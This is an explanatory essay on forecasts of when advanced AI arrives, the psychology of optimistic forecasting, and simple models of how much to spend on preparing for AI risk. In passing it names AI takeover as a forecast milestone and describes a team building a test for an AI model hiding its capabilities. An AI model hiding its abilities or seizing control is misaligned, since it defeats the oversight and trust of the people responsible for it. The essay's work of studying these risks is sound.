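# Optimistic forecasts and complacency in planning for advanced AI risk

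## What an optimistic forecast is and when it becomes complacency

People who prepare for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence don't know how much time they have. Before a government trains inspectors, or a laboratory spends a year securing its computers against theft, somebody has to estimate how soon AI systems could cause a catastrophe and how likely they are to do so. These forecasts vary enormously. The worry about optimistic forecasts is that people who expect powerful AI to come late, or to turn out well, may do less than they should.

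In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI of a stated capability will arrive. Someone who says "ten years" without saying what will have happened by then has not yet made a forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the things people mean when they give a number of years: a system with some particular skill, a visible effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, an open takeover by AI, or everyone's death.

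### Three things that go by the name of optimism

A late-arrival forecast puts advanced AI far off, say thirty years from now. It is optimistic in the sense that a late arrival would leave more time to prepare.

A favourable-outcome forecast assigns a low probability to serious harm from advanced AI, whenever the technology arrives. Someone who holds this forecast may expect advanced AI in three years and still not be very worried.

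Plan optimism concerns neither the date nor the danger. It is the expectation that one's own safety work will finish sooner, cost less or succeed more often than comparable work has, and a person with the gloomiest view of AI can have plenty of it. (Psychologists call its best-known form, underestimating how long one's own task will take, the planning fallacy.)

People who expect human-level AI sooner can also be more optimistic about AI's effects. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that the superforecasters expected human-level AI slightly sooner than the experts did, yet 69.8% of them thought AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years would be positive, compared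 with 57.5% of the experts. The comparison is loose because the twenty years end before either group's middle date for human-level AI, so many of the answers may concern weaker systems.

In another survey, researchers' forecasts for advanced AI moved earlier while their estimates of its risk rose. The research group AI Impacts has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the researchers' date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Over the same year, the median probability they gave to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

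A low probability of catastrophe also differs from a good result on balance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a more precise question about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A person could answer "5%" and still call AI's overall effect positive.

Technology enthusiasts often use "optimistic" the other way round, to mean expecting progress soon. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and found that, for the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been "too optimistic", meaning that they had expected progress a little too soon. That usage suits an investor, but for someone who needs time to finish safety work, the optimistic forecast is the one in which advanced AI arrives later.

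### Forecast, hope, target and plan

Suppose a small safety team is building a test to show whether an AI model is hiding what it can do. Its forecast is a 30% chance of a working test by June and a 75% chance by December. Its hope is June, because a laboratory will release a new model in July and the test would be in time for it. On the standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to desire it while believing it possible but not certain, so the team can quite reasonably hope for June at 30%. (Philosophers dispute whether the account is complete.)

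The team's target is the end of September, a date it chose because it is demanding enough to keep everyone moving. Its plan is to have two engineers on the work until August, rent computing time in September, and keep an older, cruder test working in case the new one is late.

These four can differ without the team having done anything wrong. Problems start when someone mistakes one for another. If the team's funder takes the September target for a forecast and promises the laboratory a test by then, the laboratory will rely on a test that the team itself gives roughly an even chance of being ready.

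### Median and distribution

A forecast that names a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A probability distribution shows how likely the forecaster thinks the event is in each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and the mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance to the year by which they give it a 90% chance.

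In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

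Ord then sorts the same distribution by American presidential terms: 28% falls in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be preparing for the wrong term by the forecaster's own numbers, and would have nothing ready for the 28% chance that it is the current one.

A late median does not by itself make a forecast reassuring. Ord's median for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong, is 2038. He still gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Two forecasters with the same median can give very different chances of arrival in those early years, which would leave the least time to prepare.

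### How far apart current timelines are

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives one of the later forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In 2026 the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in which year.

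The "if so" is easy to miss. The median expert gave 80% to the event happening at all and, on condition that it does, a median year of 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, which puts the unconditional even-odds date somewhat later. (The multiplication is rough, since it combines medians from two separate answers.)

The AI Futures Project, the small group that Kokotajlo runs, sits at the other end and has moved fast. It forecasts several milestones:

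- An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading company values so highly for coding that it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for that work.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

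In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario.

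Then, on 5 November, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a report on Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

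Ord also cites a graph by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours of forecasts on Metaculus, a public site that pools its members' predictions. Over five years, the site's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. He describes the community's current estimate as still very broad. The table compares these forecasts.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
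|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2042 |
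| The same survey | Every occupation can be automated | Even odds by 2098 |
| Metaculus, in Forethought | AGI | Average time left fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, in Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

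Some of this spread comes from wording. The AI Impacts survey asked two similarly worded questions and got dates 56 years apart, and the researchers do not know why the gap is so large. But wording does not explain the gap between the expert panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel forecast when AI would beat a 90th-percentile professional. The AI Futures Project forecast when it would match top experts at virtually everything, which is, if anything, a higher bar, and still gave a date decades earlier.

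Two other differences do matter. The panel answered six months before the METR report. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition that the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made explicit only in August. The dates therefore show how soon the technology could come under that assumption, which is not quite a prediction that it will come that soon. Even after allowing for both differences, a large disagreement about the world remains.

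There are reasons to distrust the late end of the range. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than anyone, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. As a small example, the median expert in the institute's own survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model.

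Fast forecasts have weaknesses too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, so few outsiders can check the influential finding that rests on it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that, in practice, AI inside those companies handles much shorter tasks than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the same detail, so the two camps are relying on evidence from different companies.

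The AI Futures Project had also just been badly surprised. In August, even its fastest model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers. That is good reason to change its forecast, and also some reason to treat the new one as tentative. Mowshowitz thinks the shift is in the right direction but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

What counts as "late" changes over time. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Helen Toner said at a conference in autumn 2026, "Long timelines aren’t what they used to be." Ord cites her observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant something like ten to twenty years, and that many defenders of "long" timelines now give about the same figure.

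### When preparing too little is complacency

With forecasts this far apart, some people are bound to prepare too little because they believe the wrong one. This is unfortunate and could be disastrous, but it doesn't by itself make them complacent.

Suppose two officials, Marta and Piet, run emergency planning in two countries. Each can spend 10 million on a programme that would prevent 100 million in losses if a certain kind of AI accident happens within five years. The evidence supports a probability of 20%, but Marta misreads it and believes 5%. She calculates that the programme would save 5 million on average, which is less than it costs, so she turns it down. Piet believes 20% and calculates an average saving of 20 million, twice the cost. He turns it down too, because nothing has gone wrong so far and the budget round was exhausting.

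Both countries are equally unprotected, but only Piet is complacent. Marta's decision follows from a mistaken belief, and better evidence could change it. Piet already has the estimate he needs, yet he prepares less than his own stated probabilities and stakes would justify.

Ord describes a mayor much like Piet, who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because experts also find "no eruption" credible. Ord fears that many government ministers will treat AI timelines the same way and pick whichever date they like from the credible range.

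That habit exposes a weakness in the definition, which would not count a minister as complacent if he settled on a late date because it was convenient and then prepared in line with it. One check is whether he gives the same date when he has no stake in the answer. The word "justify" also needs care, because Piet would not be complacent if he doubted that the programme worked or had a better use for the money.

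Complacency in this sense depends on whether people's actions fit their forecasts, not on how late those forecasts are. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2027 and has changed nothing is complacent, while someone who thinks it is thirty years off and funds a modest, slow research programme may be responding appropriately.

### From evidence to follow-through

An optimistic forecast can do damage only through what people do in response. People use evidence to make a forecast, the forecast affects how urgent the risk feels, that urgency shapes a plan, and someone carries out the plan. Marta's failure came at the first step and Piet's came later. Critics argue that optimistic forecasts weaken the later steps by more than the numbers warrant, so that a person who lowers their estimate of a risk from 20% to 10% stops preparing altogether.

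In November 2026, new evidence changed forecasts, created urgency and led to a plan within a small community. The evidence was the METR report. Mowshowitz complains that many people needed it, because the companies' own statements should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Some people quickly felt the urgency, including Kokotajlo, who wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Lifland and colleagues immediately proposed an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

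Mowshowitz says that any such plan must not assume the decisive events will come after 2027, and must not fail if they do. He adds that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

Putting precautions into practice is slower. Independent auditing of AI companies, for example, already has backing in state laws and in agreements with the White House, but Mother Jones reports that an organisation like METR still gets only the access that each company's own policy allows.

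## How forecasts come to be too optimistic

Marta, the official who read a 20% risk as 5%, made an honest mistake. Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why forecasts might lean towards good news, which would leave planners underprepared more often than overprepared. Some of these reasons concern how people think about their own projects or respond to new information, and others concern the organisations they work in. Almost none of the evidence is about AI, and the record of AI forecasts is messier than any of the theories would suggest.

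### The inside view and the planning fallacy

A publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new novel can think about its author, style and plot. She can also look up how many copies novels of that kind usually sell. Forecasters now call the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued in *Intuitive Prediction* that people rely far too heavily on the details of the case, even when a record of similar cases is available.

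The planning fallacy occurs when people take the inside view of their own work. Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many of their own deadlines.

The inside view tends to be too optimistic because a plan describes the project going well. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose the project faces ten independent hazards like these, each with a 5% chance of causing a delay. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty hazards it is about 36%, although none of them is likely on its own. Planners often add some time for the unexpected, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they rarely add enough because they stay too close to their original estimate.

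Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect in 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis. They telephoned each student and asked for a best guess of when the thesis would be ready, along with dates assuming the best and worst possible luck. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

| What the student estimated | Average estimate | Share of students who finished by then |
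|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 days | |

Even the worst-case estimates were about a week too short on average, and fewer than half the students met them. The one-week gap was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance, but the averages leave out four students who still had not finished when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later.

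The students who predicted a later date usually did finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so a supervisor could have learned a lot from the predictions by pushing them all back by a few weeks. Asking for the worst case removed most of the optimistic bias, but the individual predictions still missed by about 23 days on average, much the same as the best guesses, because some were now too late.

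In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students made optimistic predictions only to seem efficient. They told some students that their predictions would be checked against what happened, and this made no difference. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing a piece of academic work by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of those pieces by then.

When the researchers asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems.

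Reminding people of the past did not remove their optimism. In another experiment, students predicted when they would finish an hour-long computer assignment. One group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. On average, they predicted they would take 5.3 days, but they took 6.3. Another group also worked out when they would finish if this assignment went like the others, and described how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Again, the individual errors were no smaller, but they no longer tended toward optimism.

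*Backward planning* reports that later researchers found the same underestimation across many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. Building a safety test for AI models is this kind of task, so there is good reason to expect a team's plans for it to be too optimistic, although nobody in these experiments was working on AI.

The planning fallacy applies less to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because most forecasters are predicting somebody else's work. Developers who underestimate their own difficulties will announce dates that are too early, and safety planners who believe them will expect to have less time than they do. Outside observers may instead predict dates that are too late, as people did when Buehler and colleagues asked them to predict when someone else would finish.

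The outside view is also harder to apply to advanced AI. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant record to draw on. The date of the first machine to match human experts at everything is at least as hard to forecast, because a forecaster could compare it with earlier software, the spread of electricity or the evolution of intelligence, and get a very different date from each.

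### Good news and bad news

People are also too hopeful about things they haven't planned, such as illness. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) tested whether this is because people learn more from good news than from bad.

In a brain-scanning study, nineteen young adults estimated their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, from car theft to Parkinson's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for a person in similar circumstances. Later they estimated all 80 chances again.

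The researchers illustrate the task with cancer, giving the average risk as 30%. Someone who first estimated their risk at 40% has received good news and might lower their estimate to 31%, closing nine-tenths of the gap to the average. Someone who first said 10% has received bad news and might go up only to 14%, closing one-fifth of the gap.

Fifteen of the nineteen participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Bigger errors lead to bigger corrections, so the researchers also measured how strongly each person's corrections grew with the size of the error. Ten extra points of error went with about seven extra points of correction after good news, but only about three after bad news. The participants remembered the bad news as well as the good, so they hadn't just forgotten it.

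Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this pattern is a statistical artefact that perfectly rational people could produce.

Suppose Ana believes that the average person has a 40% chance of being robbed, but puts her own chance at 10% because she lives on a quiet street. She then learns that the average is 30%. Sharot's method counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than Ana's 10%, even though she has learned that robbery is rarer than she thought.

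The rational response follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. It is easiest to write in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new personal odds = true average odds × (old personal odds ÷ assumed average odds)

Ana's estimate of 10% equals odds of 0.11, and the 40% she assumed for other people equals odds of 0.67. Living on a quiet street therefore cuts her odds to about a sixth of theirs. The true average of 30% equals odds of 0.43, and a sixth of that is 0.07, or a chance of about 7%. Ana should lower her estimate from 10% to 7%, but the original scoring would count that as moving the wrong way after bad news.

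The probability scale can also make people look biased when they aren't. If the true chance of a misfortune is 20%, an estimate can be up to 80 points too high but at most 20 points too low, so people who learn that the risk is lower than they thought have more room to revise their estimates. Garrett and Sharot (2017) showed this in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* by simulating participants who guessed at random and then moved a random part of the way towards the truth, with no preference for good news. When most of the true figures were low, the simulated participants looked significantly optimistic in all 1,000 runs. When the true figures clustered evenly around the middle of the scale, a false bias appeared in about 5% of runs, roughly the rate expected by chance.

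Garrett and Sharot defended the original finding. They objected that Shah's team had used mostly low figures, whereas the 2011 experiment had restricted the scale so that errors in the two directions were of similar size. They also pointed to two earlier studies that had dealt with cases like Ana's by asking participants what they thought the average was, and had still found the bias.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about pleasant events. If the bias comes from the arithmetic, people should look pessimistic when they estimate their chances of rare good fortune, a prediction that Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* called crucial. Shah and colleagues reported this pessimism and found no evidence of optimistic updating in any of their five experiments. Garrett and Sharot replied that the pleasant events included receiving a present at some point in one's life, which nearly everyone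 will rate close to 100%, so their estimates can barely rise. They ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month, using frequencies from a survey of 227 people, and found the bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

Later tests have not settled the matter. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) used neutral events, which give nobody a reason to be hopeful. They still found what looked like a bias across 300 participants, and their results varied between samples and methods in ways they could not explain.

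Garrett and Sharot (*There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, 2023) then asked 100 new participants about events such as buying laundry detergent and found no bias. Unlike Burton's team, they had not registered their analysis in advance. They also reanalysed Burton's data and concluded that the effect disappears under other methods, although one measure in their table still shows it when all the experiments are pooled.

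In another experiment, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, healthy participants moved 12.5 points on average after good news about misfortunes and 8.0 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved 7.8 points either way. (The difference between the two kinds of event was itself too uncertain to rely on.)

People often seem to revise their estimates of the risk of misfortune more after good news than after bad news, but it's unclear how much of this comes from wishful thinking. It would be rash to base a theory of AI forecasting on this pattern, or on similar claims researchers have made about climate change.

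Even if people do learn more from welcome news than from unwelcome news, this bias could push AI timelines in either direction. The study participants all wanted to avoid cancer and burglary, but people differ on which AI news is welcome. METR's report that Anthropic was speeding up was good news for someone who owned shares in the company and bad news for someone with two years of safety work still to do. If both learn more from welcome news, their forecasts will diverge.

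### Denial that spreads through an organisation

Forecasts come from companies, ministries and research groups, where people pick up their colleagues' attitudes. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model of how a whole organisation can ignore bad news that every member has received.

In the model, people work on a shared project and learn that it is going badly. They care about the outcome, but their expectations also affect how they feel in the meantime. Members who accept the news can stop wasting effort on the project, but they will spend the coming months dreading the result. If they put the news out of mind, they avoid the dread but keep wasting effort.

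How much dread a person feels depends on what everyone else does. Suppose Dara works at a company with a failing product. She will lose £2,000 if her colleagues face the facts and cancel it, but £10,000 if they are in denial and keep funding it. She can't change their minds. Suppose also that dread is as bad for her as losing half the amount she expects to lose, and that denial would waste £3,000 worth of her effort.

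When her colleagues are realistic, facing the facts gives Dara 1 unit of dread, which is better than wasting 3 units through denial. When they are in denial, facing the facts gives her 5 units of dread, so denial is easier. She bears the loss itself either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Her colleagues face the same choice, so the company can settle into either general realism or general denial with the same people and the same news.

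In Bénabou's model, denial spreads only when one person's denial harms the others, and it is self-limiting when it helps them. If ignoring the news led Dara's colleagues to work harder on something that still benefits her, she would expect to lose less. The truth would then be easier to bear, and she would have less reason to join them. Denial also tends to spread from managers to staff, because a manager's mistakes usually harm the staff more than the staff's mistakes harm the manager.

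A company building dangerous AI could fit the harmful case well. An engineer who concludes that the next AI system is unsafe, but expects the company to train it anyway, gains little from knowing this except fear. Under the model, we would expect forecasts of favourable outcomes to cluster within companies, starting with their leaders.

But that is a deduction from a model, and such clusters could have other causes. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to join the company, and colleagues who share the same confidential evidence may reasonably reach the same conclusion. A better test would be to follow individual employees and see whether their estimates of the danger fall once their managers commit to a launch date.

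Not every group suppresses painful news. The AI Futures Project quickly accepted the METR report, even though the conclusion frightened the project's members. A group like that could still make collective errors, for instance if members earned respect for gloomy forecasts. Bénabou's model doesn't cover this case, because the group members in the model want relief from dread.

### Saying a number one doesn't believe

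Sometimes the forecaster knows that the forecast is too optimistic. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for cases where a project's promoters understate its cost or overstate its benefits because honest estimates would not get it approved.

In their best-known study, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared predicted and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in nearly nine cases out of ten, by 28% on average, and the estimates had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have learned something in that time, and that honest mistakes would have included more overestimates. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes such comparisons as a basis for correcting new estimates, a method called reference class forecasting.

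The argument that forecasters deliberately underestimate time and cost is strong but not conclusive. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate both even when they face a penalty for it, and the students who underestimated how long their theses would take had nothing to gain from being wrong. People can also repeat the same mistake for decades without lying, particularly if they blame each delay on bad luck. Buehler and colleagues accepted that promoters of large schemes may deliberately give low figures to win political approval, but thought this could not be the whole explanation.

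A third possibility is that forecasts are too optimistic even though nobody is biased. If a government receives honest cost estimates for ten equally useful bridges and funds the cheapest, it will tend to pick one whose estimate happened to be too low.

Anyone who relies on a forecast needs to know whether its optimism is mistaken or deliberate, because the remedies differ. A student who has overlooked past delays can make a better forecast after considering them properly. Training will not change the estimate of a promoter who already knows the real cost, so the funder would have to change what the promoter gains from a low number or ask someone who gains nothing from it.

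People in AI have reasons to shade their forecasts in different directions. A company raising money benefits if investors think powerful AI is close, and it also benefits if regulators think its products are easy to control. It might therefore predict that powerful AI will arrive soon and that the outcome will be good. A safety organisation may find it easier to raise money if the danger seems near, and a research team that wants a grant has a reason to promise quick results.

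None of this shows that any particular person is lying. Company leaders may well believe their early dates, and the inside view would produce the same error without dishonesty. Telling honest error from dishonesty would require comparing what people say in public with what they say in private, or with what they would bet.

### Which way AI forecasts have erred

If one of these biases dominated AI forecasting, most of the errors should be in the same direction, and many are. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

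In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts for the probability that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top international contest for school students. The superforecasters said 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the institute's 2026 survey and Todd's scoring of eighteen months of forecasts also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In the 2026 survey, progress nearly overtook the experts' end-of-year forecast before the survey closed.

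*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. By August they put the figure at 70–90%. Then METR's evidence of acceleration surprised them, so within a single year they had gone from expecting too much progress to expecting too little.

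Simple wishful thinking does not explain this record well. Most of the superforecasters in the institute's 2026 survey expected AI to be good for the United States, so wishful thinking should have led them to expect fast progress. Instead, superforecasters underestimated progress more than any other group. *AI 2027* warns about the dangers of advanced AI, so wishful thinking should have produced a slower scenario, but it described faster progress than has occurred so far.

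The superforecasters may have secretly wanted life to stay familiar, and the scenario's writers may have wanted attention. Supposing so would save the theory, but a theory doesn't predict much if we can defend it by supposing a suitable wish for any error.

More ordinary explanations are more convincing. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, and most technologies take longer than their promoters claim. This habit usually works well, but it produces poor forecasts when a technology really is moving unusually fast.

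People may also change their minds too slowly whether the news is good or bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* reanalysed the kind of experiment that Sharot ran and found widespread "conservatism", in which people revised their beliefs by less than the evidence warranted. A forecaster who does this while AI is speeding up will repeatedly expect advances later than they arrive, even without preferring good news.

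*AI 2027* tells a detailed story, which is a weakness because such stories tend to leave out unexpected delays, just as plans for buildings tend to leave out strikes and late deliveries.

There is also a statistical reason to expect a scenario like this to run ahead of events. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implies a 73% chance that a story set in his most likely year would be too fast, even if the forecast were perfect. *AI 2027* came out a year earlier, when his numbers were different, but a story set in the most likely year will probably be too fast under any forecast with a long tail of late dates. Grading the scenario is therefore somewhat different from grading its authors' beliefs.

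Buehler and colleagues found that students were too hopeful about their own work and too gloomy about other people's. The record of AI forecasts partly fits this pattern. The heads of AI companies expected progress slightly too soon, and outside forecasters expected it too late. But *AI 2027* was also written by outsiders, and it predicted progress too early. The record is also short, and many of its questions are about the same few models, so a single burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once.

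A wrong forecast can harm the planners who use it, whatever the reason for the error. Someone who underestimates AI out of caution, with no wish to reassure anybody, still leads planners to expect more time, just as a forecast of late arrival would.

Underestimating AI's future test scores doesn't always mean underestimating how soon it will be dangerous, because test scores and dangerous abilities can rise at different rates. If Naam is right that AI does much shorter tasks in real work than the tests imply, a forecaster could predict scores that are too low and still be about right on when AI will change the world. The error matters most when a precaution has to be ready by the time AI gains a particular ability.

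Suppose a laboratory wants better computer security in place before AI can reliably carry out hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Today's models can manage one-hour tasks, so the task length has to double three times. The laboratory's forecaster, who is careful and impartial, expects each doubling to take eight months, or two years in total. The security team thinks it needs one year, so the laboratory appears to have a year to spare.

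In fact the length doubles every four months, and the models get there in one year. The team runs over by the same proportion as the thesis students did and takes about twenty months. Even if the team starts immediately, the new security is ready eight months too late. If the laboratory first uses up its spare year, the security is ready twenty months too late.

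## How much preparation a forecast justifies

With a better forecast, that laboratory would have started work on its security earlier. But it couldn't have decided how much to spend from a probability alone, because the right amount also depends on how bad an accident would be and how much each extra unit of spending reduces the danger.

### A model of the right budget

Marta and Piet, the two officials who turned down the same programme, only had to say yes or no, but most planners choose how much to prepare. The model below shows how that choice should vary with the forecast. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

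Suppose an accident has probability p and would cause a loss of L. After a planner spends x on prevention, the probability falls to p·e^(−kx), where k measures how well the spending works. With k = 0.5, the first unit of spending removes about 39% of the risk, and the next unit removes 39% of what is left. The planner wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss:

total cost = x + p·L·e^(−kx)

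She should go on spending until a little more would save only what it costs. That happens when k·p·L·e^(−kx) equals 1, so the best budget is:

x* = (1/k)·ln(kpL)

If kpL is 1 or less, even the first bit of spending costs more than it saves, and she should spend nothing.

If the loss is 1,000 units and k is 0.5, the best budget is 9.2 units for an accident with a 20% probability, 7.8 units at 10% and 4.6 units at 2%. In each case the planner stops spending once the probability falls to 0.2%. If the probability starts below that level, the best budget is zero.

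The best budget changes much less than the forecast does. A planner who halves her estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% should cut her budget by only 15%. If she stops preparing altogether, as critics of optimistic forecasts fear, she saves 7.8 units but adds 98 to her expected loss, so stopping would be complacent even by her own estimate.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Now suppose the planner believes the probability is q when it is really p, and call the ratio p/q r. As long as she spends something, her mistake raises the total cost above the lowest possible level by:

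excess cost = (1/k)(r − 1 − ln r)

If Marta believes the chance of the accident is 2% when it is really 20%, she spends 4.6 units on preparation. This lowers the true chance to 2%, leaving an expected loss of 20 units. Her spending and expected loss total 24.6 units, compared with 11.2 for the right budget, so her optimism adds 13.4 units.

If she believes 20% when the truth is 2%, she spends 9.2 units, twice as much as she should. This raises her total from 6.6 to 9.4, an increase of 2.8. An optimistic error of the same size raises it by nearly five times as much.

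Small errors hardly matter in either direction. A planner who believes the probability is 10% when it is 20% loses 0.6 units, and one who makes the reverse error loses 0.4. But a planner who believes it is 0.1% spends nothing, and if it is actually 20%, she loses 189 units. The choice between a small budget and none can therefore matter much more than whether the forecast is 10% or 20%.

In the model, a planner who finds 2% and 20% equally believable should average the probabilities, which gives 11% and a budget of 8.0 units. Averaging the two budgets instead would give only 6.9.

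### When too much caution is the worse mistake

Optimism is the worse error here because it exposes the planner to a share of a much larger loss. If she worries too much, she can lose no more than she spends, since the model assumes that unnecessary spending wastes money and does no other harm. It also assumes that prevention works and that she can buy it gradually, starting with the most useful measures.

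A higher price alone doesn't reverse the result, because a planner who knows the price will buy less whatever she believes about the risk. The result can reverse when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose a government can ban a technology, which removes the danger but forfeits benefits worth 150 units. If the true risk is 20%, the expected loss without a ban is 200 units, so an official who believes the risk is 2% and allows the technology loses 50 units more than necessary. If the true risk is 2%, the expected loss without a ban is 20 units, so an official who believes the risk is 20% and imposes the ban loses 130 units more than necessary.

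Precautions can also be dangerous. Suppose each unit of spending in the original model raises the chance of another accident of the same size by half a percentage point, and the planner overlooks this. The more she worries, the more she spends, and the more likely the other accident becomes. The table compares the three cases.

| Kind of preparation | Cost of believing 2% when the truth is 20% | Cost of believing 20% when the truth is 2% |
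|---|---|---|
| Spending that costs only money | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| A ban that forfeits benefits worth 150 | 50 | 130 |
| Spending with an overlooked risk of its own | 1.9 | 37.3 |

"Better safe than sorry" is much better advice for a laboratory buying stronger locks than for a government deciding whether to stop a technology that might cure diseases or to put it under the control of a few companies.

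### Preparation takes time

In the model, prevention takes effect as soon as a planner funds it. In practice, training inspectors and rebuilding laboratories takes time, so even a well-funded programme can finish too late.

Suppose the time until advanced AI arrives follows a lognormal distribution, which has an early peak and a long tail of late dates, with a median of 10 years and a sigma (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time) of 1. The 80% interval then runs from about 3 to 36 years.

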